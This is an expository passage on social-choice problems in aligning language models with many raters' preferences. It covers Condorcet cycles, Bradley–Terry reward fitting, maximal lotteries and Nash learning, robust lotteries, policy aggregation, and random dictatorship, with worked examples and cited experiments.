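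Another measure is the average score of the worst fraction of a model's possible replies to a prompt. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a form of training that maximizes this measure instead of the average over all replies. The measure would catch the model that gives a dangerous answer one time in four, because the worst quarter of its replies all have a cost of 1, even though its average cost is −0.5.

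How much such limits reduce performance depends on what else the agent could do. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) examines simulated robots trained with several standard methods for limiting average unsafe behavior, and finds that the worst runs often go far over the limit. On navigation tasks, tightening control of the worst tenth of runs made the reward collapse before those runs came within the limit, because safe runs either earned little or were too rare. Controlling the worst runs worked only where a policy could reliably be both safe and successful. A chat assistant can nearly always respond safely to a dangerous prompt by refusing. Refusing sacrifices little when the only helpful answer would be harmful, but much more when a careful answer would have been both useful and safe and the model hasn't learned to write one.

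## Raters whose majority preferences run in a circle

The reward and cost models in the last two sections pool many raters' judgements into one score for each reply. Pooling can go wrong even when every rater is consistent. Suppose an assistant can answer a prompt with reply A, B or C, and its raters form three equal groups.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
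| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so each reply loses to another by two groups to one. This is called a *Condorcet cycle*. It has no *Condorcet winner*, which is a reply that beats every other reply in a majority vote.

### Why one fitted score ends in a tie

Developers usually fit rewards with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which assumes that a rater prefers reply *y* to reply *z* with probability 1/(1 + exp(*r*(*z*) − *r*(*y*))), where *r* is the reward. They choose the rewards that make the raters' comparisons most likely. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that, at the best fit, each reply's predicted average win rate equals its actual one.

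In the cycle, each reply wins 2/3 of its comparisons with one rival and 1/3 with the other, an average of 1/2. Only equal rewards predict this average for all three replies, because with unequal rewards the reply with the highest reward would have a predicted average above 1/2. All three replies therefore get the same reward, and every policy, including every lottery, has the same expected reward. If training includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model, the best policy is the reference model itself, even if it strongly favors one reply.

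In general, the fitted reward ranks replies the same way the *Borda count* does. Under this voting rule, a rater's last choice gets no points, the next one up gets one point, and so on. The rule favours replies that few people object to.

### A lottery that no reply can beat

Let the margin M(*y*, *z*) be the share of raters who prefer *y* to *z* minus the share who prefer *z* to *y*. A lottery is a probability distribution over replies, and it is a *maximal lottery* if its expected margin against every other lottery is at least zero. Checking it against each single reply is enough, because its expected margin against a lottery is a weighted average of its expected margins against single replies.

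In the cycle, M(A, B) = M(B, C) = M(C, A) = 1/3. If the lottery draws the replies with probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*, the conditions are:

- against A: (*c* − *b*)/3 ≥ 0, so *c* ≥ *b*
- against B: (*a* − *c*)/3 ≥ 0, so *a* ≥ *c*
- against C: (*b* − *a*)/3 ≥ 0, so *b* ≥ *a*

Together these give *a* ≥ *c* ≥ *b* ≥ *a*, so all three probabilities are 1/3.

This lottery wins half its comparisons against any opponent, while a policy that always gives A wins only a third against C. The lottery scores higher than each of the policies it chooses among because the score, a policy's win rate against the opponent it does worst against, is nonlinear.

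### Training a model against its own replies

A developer can't compute the lottery by listing every possible reply, so *Nash learning from human feedback* approximates it by self-play. Each reply's reward is how often raters would prefer it to another reply from the current model. The name refers to the Nash equilibrium of a game between two models, each scored by how often raters prefer its replies to the other's.

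Suppose the model currently gives A 60 percent of the time, and B and C 20 percent each. C wins 57 percent of comparisons against replies drawn from this mix, A wins 50 percent and B wins 43 percent, so training makes C more common. Once C is common enough, B does best, and once B is common enough, A does best. The model can keep cycling among the three, as the walking robot alternated between walking and lying down.

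The average can again be right when the latest policy is not. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the method in which a lottery that gives each round's model an equal chance converges to the equilibrium. It also cites a proof that the latest model itself converges if training penalizes drift from a fixed reference model. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) shows that the equilibrium with such a penalty is not exactly a maximal lottery but approaches one as the penalty shrinks. In the cycle, each reply's probability therefore approaches one third, whatever the reference model, as long as it gives all three replies some probability.

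Tsai and colleagues tested a practical variant that keeps only one final model and so loses the guarantee. After three rounds, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7 to 45.3 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8 to 18.4 percent for Mistral 7B. These results come from single runs, and GPT-4o both judged them and supplied training ratings and example replies. The test also can't show whether the models mix their replies when raters' preferences form a cycle.

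### Three colours

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues tested that directly in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025). They asked Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, for its favourite colour out of red, green and blue. For each experiment, they invented a population of raters and generated 2,048 comparisons, each by picking two colours and one rater at random. They then trained one copy of the model on a reward fitted to those comparisons and another by self-play.

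With the three-group cycle, the self-play model gave each colour about 33 percent of the time, while the other model always gave green. In theory the colours tie, but with about 680 comparisons per pair, sampling error moves each win rate by around 2 percentage points. That is enough to decide the result when training strongly favours the highest reward.

In another experiment, 60 percent of raters ranked blue first, red second and green third, and 40 percent ranked red first, green second and blue third. Blue is the first choice of a majority, and self-play chose it almost every time. Training on the fitted reward led to red, because red has the most Borda points (two for each first choice and one for each second). Five such raters give red 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. When the researchers removed green, self-play still chose blue, but reward training switched from red to blue, although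 no rater had changed their preference between the two.

These results confirm that, in a very small problem, training can reach the outcome the theory predicts. They don't establish that blue is the better answer. Every rater ranks red first or second, while 40 percent rank blue last, so someone who wants a broadly acceptable compromise could reasonably choose red.

### When more support lowers a reply's chances

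Maximal lotteries can make a reply less likely to be chosen when raters rank it higher. In a cycle of three replies, each reply's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by 60 to 40, so each has a probability of one third. Now a tenth of the raters, who had ranked A just below B, move it just above. A then beats B by 70 to 30, which raises that margin from 0.2 to 0.4 and leaves the other two at 0.2. A's probability *falls* to a quarter, B's also falls to a quarter, and C's rises to a half. C gains because it beats A, which is now stronger against B.

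Holliday and colleagues prove that a strong enough drift penalty removes this fault. With win rates measured from 0 to 1, the penalty's weight must be at least 1/8 if every rater ranks all the replies, and 3/8 if some rankings may be incomplete or inconsistent. The original experiments on Nash learning used a weight of 0.008.

The fault also appears in CoVal, an OpenAI dataset with 1,399 sets of real rankings, in each of which about 17 raters ranked four replies. In one case, with a weight of 0.01, a single rater who moved a reply up lowered its probability from 59 to 45 percent. At that weight, such reversals occurred in about 5 percent of the sets where one rater could make a noticeable difference, and at a weight of 0.1 they occurred in none. The order of training mattered more often. In at least 18 percent of all sets, training on one part of the raters and then the rest gave a different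 result from the reverse order, and the difference was typically large.

Direct preference optimization, the main alternative, trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. Moving a reply up a rater's list never lowers its probability under this method, but adding a new rater who ranks the reply first can, in one case from 87 to 27 percent.

### When the mix of raters changes

Developers also use maximal lotteries to compare whole models. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the result can depend on who votes. In the paper's example, English-speaking raters prefer model 1 to both other models and model 2 to model 3, each by 80 to 20. Spanish-speaking raters have the same preferences, except that they prefer model 3 to model 1 by 80 to 20, which creates a cycle.

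If 49 percent of the raters speak English, the pooled maximal lottery draws models 1 and 3 with probability 49.5 percent each. At 51 percent, it always picks model 1, although Spanish speakers prefer model 3 to model 1 four times in five.

Khalaf and colleagues propose a *robust lottery*, which maximizes the lowest win rate over all the mixes of raters the developer considers plausible. If any mix is possible, the robust lottery in this example draws model 1 with probability 2/3 and model 2 with probability 1/3. It wins at least 40 percent of comparisons against any rival in either group, compared with a minimum of 20 percent for model 1 alone. On votes from the public leaderboard LMArena, the ordinary lottery put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one spread it over four models. This raised the lowest win rate across language groups but modestly reduced win rates in the groups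 that were already doing best.

A developer who knows which group a user belongs to can use a different lottery for each group. In *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) learn a separate lottery for each context, such as a language or a type of task, even when raters have compared only some of the candidates in that context. In the example, English speakers would get model 1, and Spanish speakers would get one of the three models, chosen with equal probability.

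### Voting on policies by volume

So far the raters have voted on single replies. An agent that acts over many steps has far too many possible policies for anyone to rank. Adding up people's rewards instead makes the result depend on the units each person's reward is measured in, as it did with Alice and Bob's cake. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) point out in *Policy Aggregation* that someone who infers rewards by watching people act can't tell which units are right.

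Their solution replaces rewards with ranks. A policy's rank for a person is the share of all possible policies that it beats by that person's standards. They measure this share as a volume in the polytope of state-action frequencies, the convex set from the patrol example. Changing the units or the zero point of a person's rewards leaves every rank the same.

Many voting rules can work with these ranks. One of them looks for the policy whose lowest rank across people is as high as possible:

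1. Choose a target share *q*, such as 40 percent.
2. For each person, find the expected return that beats exactly that share of the polytope.
3. Use a linear program to check whether some policy gives everyone at least their required return.
4. Raise *q* if such a policy exists and lower it if not, and repeat until *q* is as high as possible.

If several policies reach the best *q*, the rule takes the one with the highest total return.

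In the three-group cycle, the polytope is a triangle whose points are the possible probabilities of A, B and C. If each group's rewards are 1, 1/2 and 0 for its first, second and third choices, the even lottery gives every group an expected reward of 1/2. That is more than the group would get from exactly half of the policies in the triangle. No policy can do better for all three groups, because their expected rewards always add up to 3/2. If group 1's rewards are multiplied by ten, the totals become 10.5 for A, 6 for B and 1.5 for C. Maximizing the total then always selects A, but the rule based on ranks still gives the even lottery.

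Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always has a rank of at least 1/*e*, or about 37 percent, for everyone. One such policy is the polytope's centre of mass. The policies that a person likes exactly as much as this one form a flat cut through the centre. Branko Grünbaum proved that any such cut leaves at least 1/*e* of a convex body's volume on each side. The centre of mass doesn't depend on people's preferences, so the search usually finds a better policy.

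In a simulation, an agent could inspect one of five warehouses at a time, and each of five people cared about a different warehouse. The researchers gave the people's rewards random scales and measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well. The index was 0.44 for maximizing the sum of rewards, 0.29 for maximizing the lowest reward, and 0.02 for both the rule above and a Borda count on ranks. The random scales were bound to hurt the first two rules, and the experiment didn't test the simple fix of rescaling everyone's rewards to run from 0 to 1 before adding them. Alamdari and colleagues say their approach needs better algorithms to handle more than thousands of people, states or actions.

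### Close majorities and unpopular favourites

In the cycle, all the lotteries give each option a one-third chance, but they differ in other cases. Suppose 51 percent of raters prefer A and 49 percent prefer B. A is the Condorcet winner, so the maximal lottery always gives A, and the minority never gets B. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* and add that a tiny shift in opinion would change the result from always A to always B. Letting the user choose from several replies doesn't help, because all of them would be A. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that extra samples from a Nash policy don't ensure that every user eventually finds one they like.

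*Random dictatorship* draws one rater at random and gives that rater's favourite reply. Here it gives A 51 percent of the time and B 49 percent, so there is a 97 percent chance that at least one of five replies is B. Raters also have no reason to lie, since naming another reply only makes their favourite less likely. The method will appeal to people who accept the earlier argument for giving rival claimants fair chances.

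Random dictatorship uses only raters' first choices. Suppose each of 100 raters has a different favourite, worth 1 to that rater and nothing to anyone else, and all of them value the same second choice at 0.9. Random dictatorship always gives a reply that 99 of the 100 consider worthless, so the average value is 0.01. The shared second choice has an average value of 0.9 and beats every favourite by 99 to 1, so the maximal lottery always picks it. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, the loss from random dictatorship grows in proportion to the number of options.

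| Rule | Cycle | 51 percent for A, 49 for B | 100 favourites and a shared second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fitted reward | Tie | Always A | Second choice |
| Maximal lottery | 1/3 each | Always A | Second choice |
| Random dictatorship | 1/3 each | A 51%, B 49% | Each favourite 1% |
| Highest minimum rank | 1/3 each | A 50%, B 50% | Second choice |

The last rule does well in all three columns, but its choice doesn't depend on how many people prefer each option. With 99 people for A and one for B, it would still select B half the time.

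Random dictatorship also needs more data than developers usually collect. If half the raters rank the replies A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. Every pair also splits evenly if half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, but the first choices are then B and C instead of A and C. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which divisions of first choices are consistent with the comparisons, and build a policy that gives each group of raters with the same first choice at least a guaranteed fraction of its share. Sometimes the comparisons determine the group sizes exactly. A group can't be larger than its favourite's lowest win rate, which in the cycle is a third, so each of the three groups must be exactly a third.

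*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) makes a different objection to Nash learning, that preparing for the worst opponent is needlessly pessimistic. An assistant's users aren't trying to defeat it. If the assistant's only competitor always gave A, two thirds of the raters would prefer an assistant that always gave C, while the maximal lottery would win only half the time. The objection is weaker when a developer has no particular competitor in mind, because preparing for the worst case then only means choosing a policy that no alternative beats by a majority on average.

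### How strongly people care

A comparison records which reply a rater prefers but not by how much. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, shows how leaving out the strength of preferences can reverse a result. In the example, three models learn from one another's outputs, with influence of 1/4, 3/8 and 3/8. The first model's reward is 6 for reply A and 0 for reply B, while each of the other two has a reward of 0 for A and 1 for B. Weighted by influence, A has a total reward of 1.5 and B has 0.75, although the models that prefer B hold 3/4 of the influence.

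Comparisons give the opposite answer. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the first reply wins almost 100 percent of the time under the first model, and the second reply wins 73 percent of the time under each of the other two. Because no reply can win more than 100 percent of the time, the first reply's lead over an even split is at most 50 points, however strong the preference, and contributes at most 0.5 × 1/4 = 0.125. The second reply's 23-point lead under the other two models contributes 0.23 × 3/4 = 0.17, so the second reply wins overall.

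Random dictatorship doesn't fix this. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) warns that random dictatorship can carry out a majority's weak preferences even when doing so harms the minority much more than it benefits the majority.

Defenders of maximal lotteries can reply that every method based on comparisons has this problem, and that maximal lotteries have the best worst-case guarantee. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem for raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model, with rewards between 0 and 1, where η measures how sharply raters' choices respond to differences in reward. When η is large, the best policy's average reward is at most about η/2 times that of the maximal lottery. No rule that sees one anonymous comparison per rater can guarantee a smaller ratio, and choosing the policy with the highest fitted reward can raise the ratio to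 about η. The guarantee is still weak, since with η = 20 the maximal lottery's average reward could be only about a tenth of the best policy's.

Another approach is to collect more information from each rater. One comparison per rater can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two replies from one split evenly between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under some assumptions about how people choose, two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the distribution of preferences, and so to optimize any measure of welfare the developer chooses. The time a rater takes to decide may also show how strongly they feel. But these methods infer strength of preference from behaviour, and a rater who answers more quickly and consistently than another may be more careful without caring more about the outcome.
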